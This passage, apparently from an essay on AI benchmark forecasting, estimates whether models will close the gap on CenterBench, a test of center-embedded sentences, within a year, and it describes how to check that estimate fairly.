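Checking whether the fixed gap has closed would take little compute. Jiang and Zhai's test had 200 pairs of puzzles with 2,048 names, and GPT-5.4 used about 6.4 million reasoning tokens to answer them all at high effort. But if nobody repeats the test, the gap will become another censored case.

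### Second forecast: clauses inside clauses

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, October 2025) is old enough to check a one-year forecast. It tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside each other, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". At the hardest of six levels, a reader has to match seven nouns with seven verbs.

The full CenterBench test has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences. Half the sentences describe likely events and half describe unlikely ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. A model that follows the grammar should do equally well on both.

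Madhusudan and colleagues tested models from three developers, each with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, scores fell from about 80% at the first level to between 24% and 52% at the sixth. From the third level on, the models did better when the events were likely, which suggests that they were partly guessing from what usually happens. Reasoning improved accuracy, though the written reasoning still showed some of the same shortcuts. The lag therefore affects this study too, because the steep decline occurred when models answered without reasoning.

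The two methods give different forecasts for CenterBench a year later. Under the survival curve, it has a 90% chance of remaining below a 90% score in October 2026. The index forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which was the best model without reasoning. If the frontier gained 14 points a year from that level, the best models of October 2026 would be about 23 points ahead. A score of 52% at the hardest level would then rise to 88% with WeirdML's slope or 99% with ARC-AGI-1's. Reasoning could raise it further.

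The index forecast is more convincing for CenterBench, because the researchers didn't filter its sentences to defeat the strongest models, and the models they tested were already several months old. A reasonable estimate is a 25% chance that the best reasoning models still scored below 90% on CenterBench after one year.

The questions and code are public, so anyone can compare that estimate with the result. A fair check would report the sixth level separately, since easy questions could hide failures there, and would compare likely with unlikely sentences. People would also need to review the answers marked wrong, because the automatic scoring sometimes rejected correct answers that left out a detail, though it agreed with human judgment 98.95% of the time on the likely sentences.

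The human comparison is too small to serve as a threshold. It tested 24 volunteers on eight sentences, none above the fourth level. A score above 90% would close the gap under the fixed-score rule, but it would still be unclear how the models compare with people on the hardest sentences.
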